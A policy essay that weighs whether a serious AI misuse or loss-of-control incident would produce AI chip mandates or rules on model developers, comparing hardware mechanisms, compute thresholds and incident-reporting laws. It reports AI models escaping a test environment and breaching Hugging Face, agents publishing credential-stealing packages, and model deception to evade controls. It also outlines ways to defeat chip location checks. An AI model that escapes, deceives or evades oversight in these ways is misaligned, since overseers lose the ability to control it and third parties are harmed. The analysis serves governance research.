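# Whether a major AI misuse or loss-of-control incident would produce AI chip mandates

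## Chip mandates, model rules and how disasters change policy

Large artificial intelligence (AI) models run on AI chips, specialized processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A government that wants to control what people do with AI, or what AI systems do on their own, can regulate the chips, the data centres and cloud companies that operate them, or the models and their developers. A disaster might force a government to choose among these options. It could be a biological or cyber attack in which the attackers got substantial help from AI, or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorized and they do not promptly stop it. No AI incident that serious is on record, so forecasts of how governments would respond are based on smaller incidents, bills already before legislatures and what governments did after disasters in other fields.

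Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to act on computers by itself, disables a hospital network's systems. Congress could require chip makers to build in a way to locate their chips or switch them off. It could require the company that rented out the chips to verify its customers' identities. Or it could require the model's developer to test the model before release, report incidents, keep the ability to shut the model down, or pay for the damage. Some of these laws might not have protected the hospitals, because each regulates something different.

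A chip mandate is a legal requirement that AI chips include, or be sold with, a mechanism that reports or limits where or how people use them. A model rule is a legal requirement for an AI model or for the company that develops or deploys it. Everyday terms can refer to either one. For example, "kill switch", as in the AI Kill Switch Act, could mean a circuit in a chip or a developer's duty to be able to stop its own model.

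Rules for data centres and cloud providers lie between chip mandates and model rules, and they require no changes to the chip itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for reports on very large computing clusters (above 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking) and for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. It was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, rates much of this approach as usable now, because cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing. But a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the work over several others or go abroad, and a company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check on it.

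### What a mechanism in the chip can do

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a hardware-enabled mechanism as a hardware function that helps carry out an AI policy. The function may sit in the chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or in a part of the server such as a network card, and some versions need only a software update. Hardware attracts regulators because chips, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied over the internet, and because a handful of companies dominate the supply. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover them without affecting ordinary electronics.

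Four mechanisms matter most here: location verification, licences to run, metering and remote disabling.

Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or facility where it is allowed to be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Internet traffic is slower than light, and designers can narrow the estimate by allowing for typical delays and combining timings from several servers. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

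An owner who delays the replies gains little, since the regulator can assume the worst about a chip it cannot locate. A fast private line is a bigger problem because its shorter delays make the chip look closer than it is. Extracting the secret key is worse still, because the owner can then load it onto a different chip in a permitted country. Even a perfect location check shows only where the chip is, not what it is computing or who has rented it, so a chip in an approved data centre in Virginia would pass even if a customer were using it to attack a power company.

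A second possibility is to make the chip depend on a licence, a digital key signed by a regulator or another issuer that unlocks a set amount of computation. A meter counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another key. Ansari describes a RAND scheme that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. O'Gara and colleagues explain how to prevent obvious frauds with a signature that exposes forged licences, a rising serial number that prevents reuse, and a device number that ties each licence to one chip. Intel already sells a similar system, in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor. But the licence limits only the amount of computation, so whoever decides whether to issue the next one needs other information to judge what the computation is for.

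Metering could supply part of that information. The simplest meters produce a signed count of clock cycles or arithmetic operations, which a regulator can compare with the owner's declaration. More ambitious meters try to classify the work being done. According to Ansari, classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Users can also split a job among sites so that no single meter shows the total. It is harder still to prove details such as which data went into a model or whether a safety test took place. Even an accurate meter could miss misuse, because an attacker who queries a finished model may need very little computation, and a meter designed to detect giant training runs would probably register nothing unusual.

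The same mechanisms can be used to disable chips remotely as a sanction. An authority withholds the next licence, or a chip that fails its location check shuts itself down. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each need regular authorization, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To stop a runaway model this way, someone would have to know which chips it was running on, and copies on other hardware would keep running. Ansari considers the main objection political, since few states would want a foreign government to be able to turn off their computers.

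Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term engineering, while tamper-resistant metering and off-switches still need research. According to one estimate in the survey, full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Meanwhile, the installed base, meaning the AI chips already sold and running when a mandate takes effect, keeps growing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore put special value on methods that owners can add to existing chips. Without such methods, a law passed in the month after a disaster might not affect the hardware involved.

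### Exported chips, all chips and compute thresholds

A chip mandate may cover only exported chips or every chip on the market. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but evidence suggests smugglers move them through third countries. The controls don't let officials see where a chip goes after it is sold. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would address this problem by requiring location verification for exported chips.

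A law requiring trackers only on exported chips would do little about an AI agent that escapes its operators inside an American data centre. A mandate for all chips could reach that data centre, but it would also burden American companies and their customers. O'Gara and colleagues list several drawbacks: new ways for trade secrets to leak, sealed enclosures that make maintenance harder, false alarms that interrupt training across thousands of chips, and a regulator with broad surveillance powers. Support for trackers on exported chips is therefore weak evidence of support for trackers in every American server. If Congress passed the export-only law after an incident, it would still be a chip mandate, though a narrow one.

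A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Such rules are model rules because they put duties on the developer and don't require changes to the chip. They can be confused with chip mandates because the threshold measures work done by chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting duty.

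Ansari points out that regulators depend on developers' own figures for training computation. Developers can also gain capability while staying below the threshold, for instance by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after its initial training, or using more computation to run a model than to train it. A law requiring meters on chips could check the reported figures. It would add a chip mandate to the model rule, but would still miss some of these methods.

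### How a disaster reaches the statute book

A government's choice among these objects is an example of a general problem that political scientists have studied for decades. Their best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984, updated 2013), which describes three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, some conditions get officials' attention while others go unnoticed. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and argue over them, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. A law can pass when the three streams come together for a limited period, called a policy window.

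Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows for policy change close unused. Attention shifts in days, but workable proposals take years to develop, so they generally have to exist beforehand. Kingdon describes advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", hoping for a problem to attach them to. To survive that long, an idea has to look technically feasible and reasonably cheap, fit the values of the specialists who judge it, and have a reasonable chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians.

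After an AI disaster, a proposal may pass because it is ready, even if its designers had another problem in mind. Location verification was developed largely for export controls, and it is closer to deployment than tamper-resistant metering. Its supporters could propose it immediately after an AI-assisted attack, whether or not a location check could have prevented the attack. Any model rule already in draft would have the same advantage.

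Much then depends on what people think the problem is. Cairney and Zahariadis use the example of tobacco, which over five decades has been seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal product that people may freely choose, and the cause of an epidemic. A single AI attack could likewise be blamed on smuggled chips, a careless developer or badly defended hospitals, and each explanation would support a different law.

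In this theory, the disaster is a focusing event, which the political scientist Thomas Birkland defines as a sudden, harmful and uncommon event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies have little chance to settle on an account of the event before everyone else hears of it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. The size of these effects depends on the event and on who is already organized around the subject.

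An AI incident could resemble either of two cases contrasted in the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*, a book that compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill clean-up legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were harder to see and which came during an already polarized debate, produced less concrete results.

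Public attention also fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that a solution is near. People gradually realize what the solution would cost and who benefits from things as they are. Interest then declines, and in the last stage the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle most likely where a minority suffers, where the arrangements that cause the harm benefit a majority or a powerful group, and where the problem no longer excites the public. An AI disaster with few direct victims would meet the first two conditions fairly well. The third is doubtful as long as new AI systems keep making news.

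Downs argues that agencies and programmes set up while public interest is high almost always outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later test of Downs's idea, found that government reorganization peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. For chip mandates, that leaves little time to settle a technical standard unless engineers have already done most of the work.

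None of this gives a probability that an incident would lead to chip mandates. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can identify causes precisely enough to make Kingdon's streams more than a flexible metaphor. The theories are more useful for deciding what to look for and, above all, for avoiding counting the wrong thing as success.

Attention, a bill and a rule in force are separate outcomes. Headlines, polls and hearings show that an incident has reached the agenda. A bill is a written proposal that may sit in committee for years, as the deadlock before the Exxon Valdez illustrates. A rule in force puts a duty on companies that the government can enforce, but it can be temporary. Executive Order 14110 was revoked about fifteen months after it was signed. A chip mandate involves a further delay, because it can be in force for years before most of the chips in use carry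 the mechanism.

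## The case that a serious incident would lead to chip mandates

Most of the argument that a disaster would produce chip mandates comes from advocates of compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through the computing power it needs. They mainly write about what governments should do, so the prediction has to come from several works read together. It has four premises:

1. Computing power is the easiest part of AI to govern. Officials can detect large training runs, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity. They can keep chips from a buyer, and they can count both the chips and the operations the chips perform. A few firms make nearly all of the advanced ones.
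2. A rule for a model's developer loses its force once other people have copies of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or repair its safeguards.
3. Legislators and think tanks have already drafted chip mandates.
4. A government in a crisis adopts a measure that is ready.

If all four are true, a serious AI-assisted attack or loss of control would probably lead to a chip mandate, whether or not the mandate could have prevented the harm.

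The claim that chips are easy to govern draws heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues published in 2024. The supply chain is narrow. Ansari reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features under 14 nanometres, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors. A mandate could reach almost every new AI chip through a handful of companies. But counting chips is much easier than controlling them remotely, and Ansari notes that Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

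The advantage may also shrink. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) notes that a capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's model, steadily more actors would find the capability worth acquiring as costs fall. Ansari describes start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this method can produce models that match the most advanced ones. If it can, regulators will find it harder to rely on training runs being large and visible.

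The argument about copied weights is strong but limited. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that control of models could become impossible once they have spread. But its proposed measures include better security at AI companies and limits on open release, both of which are model rules. A chip mandate might also fail where a model rule had failed, since a downloaded model may run on a single server.

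Drafts of chip mandates already exist. One is the Chip Security Act, a location-verification bill for exported chips, whose supporters have already prepared answers to its critics. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in back door for law enforcement. Congressman Bill Foster went further in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), where he proposed circuits that prove a chip's location together with time-limited licences, and suggested that countries could eventually cooperate on licensing AI chips.

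Both proposals respond to smuggling, so even if advocates attached them to another kind of disaster, they might not reach the chips involved.

Kingdon's work on policy windows supports the premise about crises, and some advocates plan around it. Barnett and colleagues write that an emergency may "unfortunately" be necessary before governments become concerned enough to consider halting dangerous AI. The premise also depends heavily on what "ready" means, since a bill can be ready for a vote before anyone has built the device it requires.

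### What a plan for halting dangerous AI asks of chips

In a paper, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. One of their plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", closely matches the scenario here. In it, world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Governments first deal with the emergency, then set up a global system for monitoring computing power.

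Under that system, authorities would strictly limit how much computation anyone could use for training. They might switch chips off or permit only workloads they could verify. If existing models were dangerous, the authorities might also have to monitor people who ran or modified them. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but say this might not be possible if dangerous models had already spread or needed very little computing power.

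The chips would report their location and status, and secure hardware would monitor their activity or enforce limits on it. Inspectors would check that new chips left the factory with the required mechanisms. Barnett and colleagues also consider chips that can run a finished model but cannot train one efficiently, and models that work only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights harder to use.

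Knowing where chips are matters most during an emergency. Barnett and colleagues think authorities could shut down an escaped AI system fairly easily if it remained in a few data centres, but that finding copies running on personal computers around the world could be "effectively impossible". Officials who had just been through such a search would have an obvious reason to demand chips that report where they are.

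The paper also grades each measure for technological readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. The authors describe these as preliminary best estimates. A selection shows how the grades fall:

| Measure | Who or what has to change | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
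| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | Supply chain | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | Data centres | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the data-centre level | Data centres | High |
| Require developers to report model capabilities | Developers | High |
| Limit the open release of models | Developers | High |
| Concentrate AI chips in declared data centres | Data centres | Medium |
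| Make chips that can run models but not train them | Chips | Medium |
| Track location through secure hardware | Chips | Low |
| Monitor or restrict use through hardware-enabled mechanisms | Chips | Low |
| Verify that new chips carry the required mechanisms | Chips and factories | Low |

These grades are a problem for the argument. If governments take what is ready, they will probably prefer inspectors in data centres and reporting duties for developers, and leave most chip mechanisms for later. The researchers who gave the grades want governments to have the chip mechanisms, so hostility to the idea can't explain the grades.

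Even the most drastic proposal in the paper, a moratorium on making new AI chips, doesn't depend on a chip mandate. Rival states could check each other's compliance by watching the chip factories, which are expensive, large and fragile. A government could therefore focus its response on computing power without requiring anyone to add a mechanism to a chip.

### Which mechanisms could meet a deadline

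Advocates often describe chip mechanisms as available in principle. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist but concede that not all are ready to deploy, "particularly those involving hardware modifications".

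O'Gara and colleagues reached a similarly qualified view after a workshop in August 2024 with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Besides location verification and licences to run, they examined two options. Verifiable reports on training and use would let an outsider confirm facts such as how much computation a developer used, without seeing the model. Verifiable cluster configuration would show how many chips an operator had connected at high speed, and encrypted links between chips could also cap that number.

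O'Gara and colleagues present location verification as an aid to an existing policy. They reserve caps on clusters and operating licences for circumstances in which the risks justify them. A serious incident might persuade a government that those circumstances had arrived, which supports the prediction. But the researchers also say that all four options still need protection against tampering, safeguards for trade secrets, designs that suit many kinds of cluster, and better knowledge of costs and lead times. They find the options promising enough to justify research, but that does not mean the options are ready for a legal deadline.

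Ansari is more sceptical in a survey published in April 2026, which sorts mechanisms into four levels, from those with working products to those with no clear route to being built. Everything at the top level operates outside the chip: cloud companies' records, classification of workloads, power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection, refusal of service by cloud companies, export controls and reporting duties for large training runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance (2026)*, published three months later, cites such surveys for the view that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. It proposes a chip that runs AI at full speed and slows down only when necessary.

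A mandate could take effect sooner if existing chips can comply after a software or firmware update than if manufacturers must design new ones.

| Mechanism | Can existing chips use it? | Time or stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check based on reply times | Yes, if they can keep a secret key secure | Near-term engineering | Shows where a chip is, not what it is doing |
| Basic licence to run, in firmware | Yes, if they have certain security features | Perhaps within a year | The owner has physical possession of the chip |
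| Meter based on existing performance counters | Possibly | No firm estimate | The counters were meant for debugging |
| Tamper-resistant meter or off-switch | No | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread | No working prototype |
| Built-in limit on connections between chips | No | Speculative | Training may need fewer fast connections over time |

Location verification is the best candidate for quick legislation. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal addressed to the US export-control agency, argues that companies could introduce location checks based on reply times "with little delay" because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking a low grade, but they were grading secure hardware features. A software timing check is easier to deploy but also easier to defeat.

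The estimate for firmware licences should be treated with more caution. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls (2024)* describes a minimal design that would disable a chip without an up-to-date licence, and estimates that existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they have some relatively common security features. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research. Both can be right, because engineers can build a basic licensing system long before anyone can trust it to withstand a determined owner. According to Ansari, a RAND report on hardware mechanisms found that the security features in Nvidia's H100 were designed to protect customers who share a cloud service, and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

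Existing chips could also support a rough form of metering. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, traffic between chips and power. Ansari considers these the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest owner, since firmware can access them. Stronger designs need new hardware. One would put a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure to supervise everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and would erase its secret keys if someone broke the seal. Nobody has published figures on how much this would slow the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)*, which supports such designs, presents its mechanisms as rough sketches, some of which may prove impractical or undesirable.

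How secure a mechanism must be depends on whom the government is trying to stop. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly look for flaws in software, and existing techniques can deal with many of those. A well-funded group might attack selected chips physically. A state laboratory could take a chip apart, but it could not easily do this to thousands of chips, so Ansari worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture. Against states, he recommends hardware on which inspectors can detect tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat.

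A domestic mandate would be technically easier than the export mandate now in draft, because American cloud companies have staff, premises and contracts that a regulator can inspect. Most of them would also gain little from tampering with their own chips, while smugglers have a strong reason to try. The technology is therefore closest to adequate for large American data centres, but the companies that run them and their lobbyists are also best placed to object.

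Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, argue that the main constraint on this kind of regulation is political, not technological. They ask who would verify the data under an American mandate, how the verifiers would keep it secure, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They expect companies to resist even a system that collects no private information, and point to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court could settle whether the government could compel such help.

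Their conclusion is persuasive for location verification, where engineers are close to a usable system, but much less so for meters and off-switches. Bernabei and colleagues themselves repeatedly make their chip proposals conditional on the technology proving feasible, and Ansari's survey suggests that most of these mechanisms have not yet proved feasible.

### The chips already in use

Even if Congress mandated the mechanism in all new AI chips and every manufacturer complied, chips already in use would still run without it. Their share of the world's AI computing power would depend on how fast the total was growing.

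Let *C* be the total on the day when compliant chips begin to ship, and suppose the total grows *g*-fold each year. After *n* years it is *C* × *g*^*n*. If no older chip retires, the older chips still supply *C*, so their share is

*C* ÷ (*C* × *g*^*n*) = 1 ÷ *g*^*n*.

Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast of a tenfold increase in AI computing power over two years, which makes *g* about 3.2. They also cite estimates of a hundredfold increase by 2030, based partly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Over five years, that makes *g* about 2.5. (O'Gara and colleagues' figure of more than fourfold a year is for the computation in the largest training runs, not the total stock of chips.) The third column below shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

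| Years after compliant chips begin to ship | Older chips' share if *g* = 3.2 | If *g* = 2.5 | If *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 20% |

At the growth rates in the first two columns, a mandate would cover most computing power within two years of compliant chips reaching the market. Older chips would then supply between a tenth and a sixth of the total. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would still supply a fifth after four years. These shares would be higher if some manufacturers evaded the mandate and lower if older chips were retired or updated.

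A mandate would start to change the stock of chips only when compliant chips ship, which could be well after the law passes. Ansari estimates that developing the mechanism would take 18 months to four years, and manufacturers would continue to sell exempt chips without it during that time. If *g* is 3.2, the stock of exempt chips would be nearly six times larger after 18 months and about a hundred times larger after four years. If *g* is 2.5, it would be about four times larger after 18 months and 39 times larger after four years.

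A small share can also be a large amount of hardware. If, for illustration, the older stock were equivalent to one million H100s, it would supply only 1% of the world's AI computing power after four years of growth at the faster rate. The chips would still run as fast as before, and there would be enough of them for ten clusters of 100,000, about the scale that O'Gara and colleagues associated with the most advanced developers in 2024.

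Older chips might even become more useful to an attacker. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous capability halved every year. After four years, a million older chips could do what would have taken 16 million at the start. Owners who retire chips may sell them rather than destroy them, and the buyers may be harder for a regulator to find than the original data centre. A mandate could raise the resale price by making unmonitored chips scarce.

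*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)*, which supports hardware governance, accepts that the rules would not cover older chips for a substantial period. But it argues that regulators need to cover new computing power as it is added, and compares this with the gradual removal of leaded petrol and of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. The table supports this argument if the aim is to control the largest future training runs, since older chips would make up a shrinking share of what those runs needed. The argument is weaker for an attack that needs only a few hundred chips, because the attacker could choose old ones.

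### Public attention and lead times

Full on-chip mechanisms might take five and a half to eight years, a period that would include at least two congressional elections and one presidential election. No one can say how long the public would stay concerned after an AI disaster, but Downs's account of how alarm gives way to awareness of costs suggests this concern would fade well before most chips complied.

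For the prediction to be right, however, public attention only has to last until Congress passes the law. After that, a legal duty can continue without headlines. The mandate would be vulnerable in the years between passage and compliance, when chip makers can ask for extensions, exemptions or repeal while the public is thinking about something else. Executive Order 14110 lasted about fifteen months, less than the shortest development time in Ansari's survey.

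An international agreement would take longer still. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American plans for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries then took three years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another year to bring it into force. A chip mandate for the American market could come much faster, and it could affect buyers elsewhere because American firms design so many AI chips.

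So an incident could lead to a chip mandate within months, but the mandate would take years to reach most data centres. The proposals that could be both adopted and implemented quickly are narrow: a location check for exported chips, or perhaps a firmware licence for recent chips with the right security features.

### How advocates answer the problem of delay

One answer is to start with firmware updates, which can reach chips that customers already own, so a mandate would not have to wait for new chips to outnumber the old. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* follows the same reasoning and recommends staged deadlines, with early ones for mechanisms that present chips can support and later ones for those that need years of research. A legislature could copy this structure after a disaster and claim a quick result.

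But someone has to install the update. A regulator can require a large cloud company to install it and then check, but a buyer of smuggled chips would have no reason to cooperate, and chips without the required security features could not be included at all. Firmware would therefore cover law-abiding owners first, which might be enough to prevent accidents at major companies but would do little about the black market that prompted the drafts.

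O'Gara and colleagues also suggest saving time by concentrating on the most advanced developers. There are only a few of them, and they keep very large numbers of chips together. A regulator could cover a cluster of 100,000 chips by dealing with a single operator, whereas the same number in small offices might have thousands of owners. This approach suits a loss of control that begins inside a major developer's data centre. But the operator could also cut the power there, and Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre monitoring and restriction as ready now. The mechanism in the chip would have to offer something more, such as proof to an outsider that the operator had complied.

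The most convincing answer is to build the mechanisms before a crisis. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research "cannot be purely reactive" because hardware changes take so long to reach commercial production. They want engineers to create tools that governments can later decide whether to use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, recommended public funding for this research and a commercial incentive. The Commerce Department would define security and governance features, and exported chips that had them would be exempt from new restrictions. Chip makers would then have a reason to install the features before a disaster or a mandate.

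If that policy succeeded, an incident would be considerably more likely to lead to a mandate. Once most new chips carried a dormant location check or licensing system, legislators responding to an attack would only need to order companies to switch it on. They could set a deadline only months away, and the mandate would cover chips sold with the feature in earlier years, which would otherwise be exempt. If the attack came before manufacturers had added these features, legislators would have to choose between a narrow firmware rule and a requirement for chips that no one had yet built.

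## The case that new rules would fall on models and developers

A developer can change how its model behaves without waiting for new chips. If the model is closed, meaning that customers can reach it only through servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, the developer can suspend accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model within hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a similar step in February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people because of a problem with the content. A legislature that wanted quick results after a disaster would find this speed attractive.

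The developer is also the most likely target of blame. After a disaster, people look for someone who could have prevented it. An attacker may be unknown or abroad, and in a loss of control there may be no attacker. The developer is usually well known, with records of what its model did and some means of stopping it. The chip maker did not decide what the model could do, and the same kind of chip runs thousands of harmless jobs. Journalists, victims' lawyers and senators would probably start with the developer. This is an inference that no AI disaster has tested, and it assumes that investigators can tell which model was involved.

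Governments can also build on existing laws that regulate developers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, although the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027.

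### What the existing laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An attack that shut down hospitals and killed patients would qualify.

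Cyber incidents without physical damage are harder to classify. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems before they added the rules for models, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

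The Act may also miss models that a company uses only internally, because it covers models placed on the EU market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, even though an internal model was mainly responsible. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model caused a disaster in Europe, the Commission could use these powers without waiting for a new law.

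The three American laws share most of their wording. They apply to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident that a frontier developer must report:

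- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- deception by a model to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A biological attack with mass casualties would meet this definition if the model's help went beyond what the attackers could have found elsewhere. Even a very costly cyberattack might not meet it if criminals directed the model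 throughout, and legislators would then have an obvious gap to close.

The table compares the four laws. The last column lists possible amendments, some of which come from earlier bills or published proposals.

| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline for reports | Maximum fine | What an amendment could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, two days for critical infrastructure and five for serious cyber breaches | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Near misses; incidents that involve only internal models |
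| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Escapes and autonomous cyberattacks that cause no injury; powers to investigate |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Official approval before a developer may operate a model |

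All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The state fines are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. The penalty clauses for failing to report apply only to large developers, so smaller ones must report but face no fine under those clauses. None of the three laws explicitly authorizes officials to shut a model down. A developer could act within hours, but a state official would need some other legal authority to force it to.

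### What legislators could add, and how fast

Under Kingdon's theory, a crisis favours proposals that already exist, and legislators have many because they removed so much from earlier bills. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators also dropped a yearly independent audit, which would have begun in 2030. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned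 developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Such proposals can return even without a disaster. Illinois enacted the audit requirement in July 2026, about nine months after California passed SB 53 without it.

Newer proposals respond to the Hugging Face breach. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. State officials could compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish their findings. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations.

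The latest rewrite of the RAISE Act gives one indication of how fast such changes could pass. Legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026 and the governor signed it on 27 March, 80 days later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. But the governor had already negotiated the changes with lawmakers, and the rewrite removed the ban on risky releases. A bill that added duties would probably meet more resistance from companies. The act as a whole will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. That is roughly the shortest estimate of the time needed to develop a full on-chip mechanism.

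Unlike a chip mandate, a model rule applies to every covered developer on the day it takes effect, because there is no installed base of chips to replace. California also moved faster than New York, with SB 53 taking effect just under a year after it was introduced.

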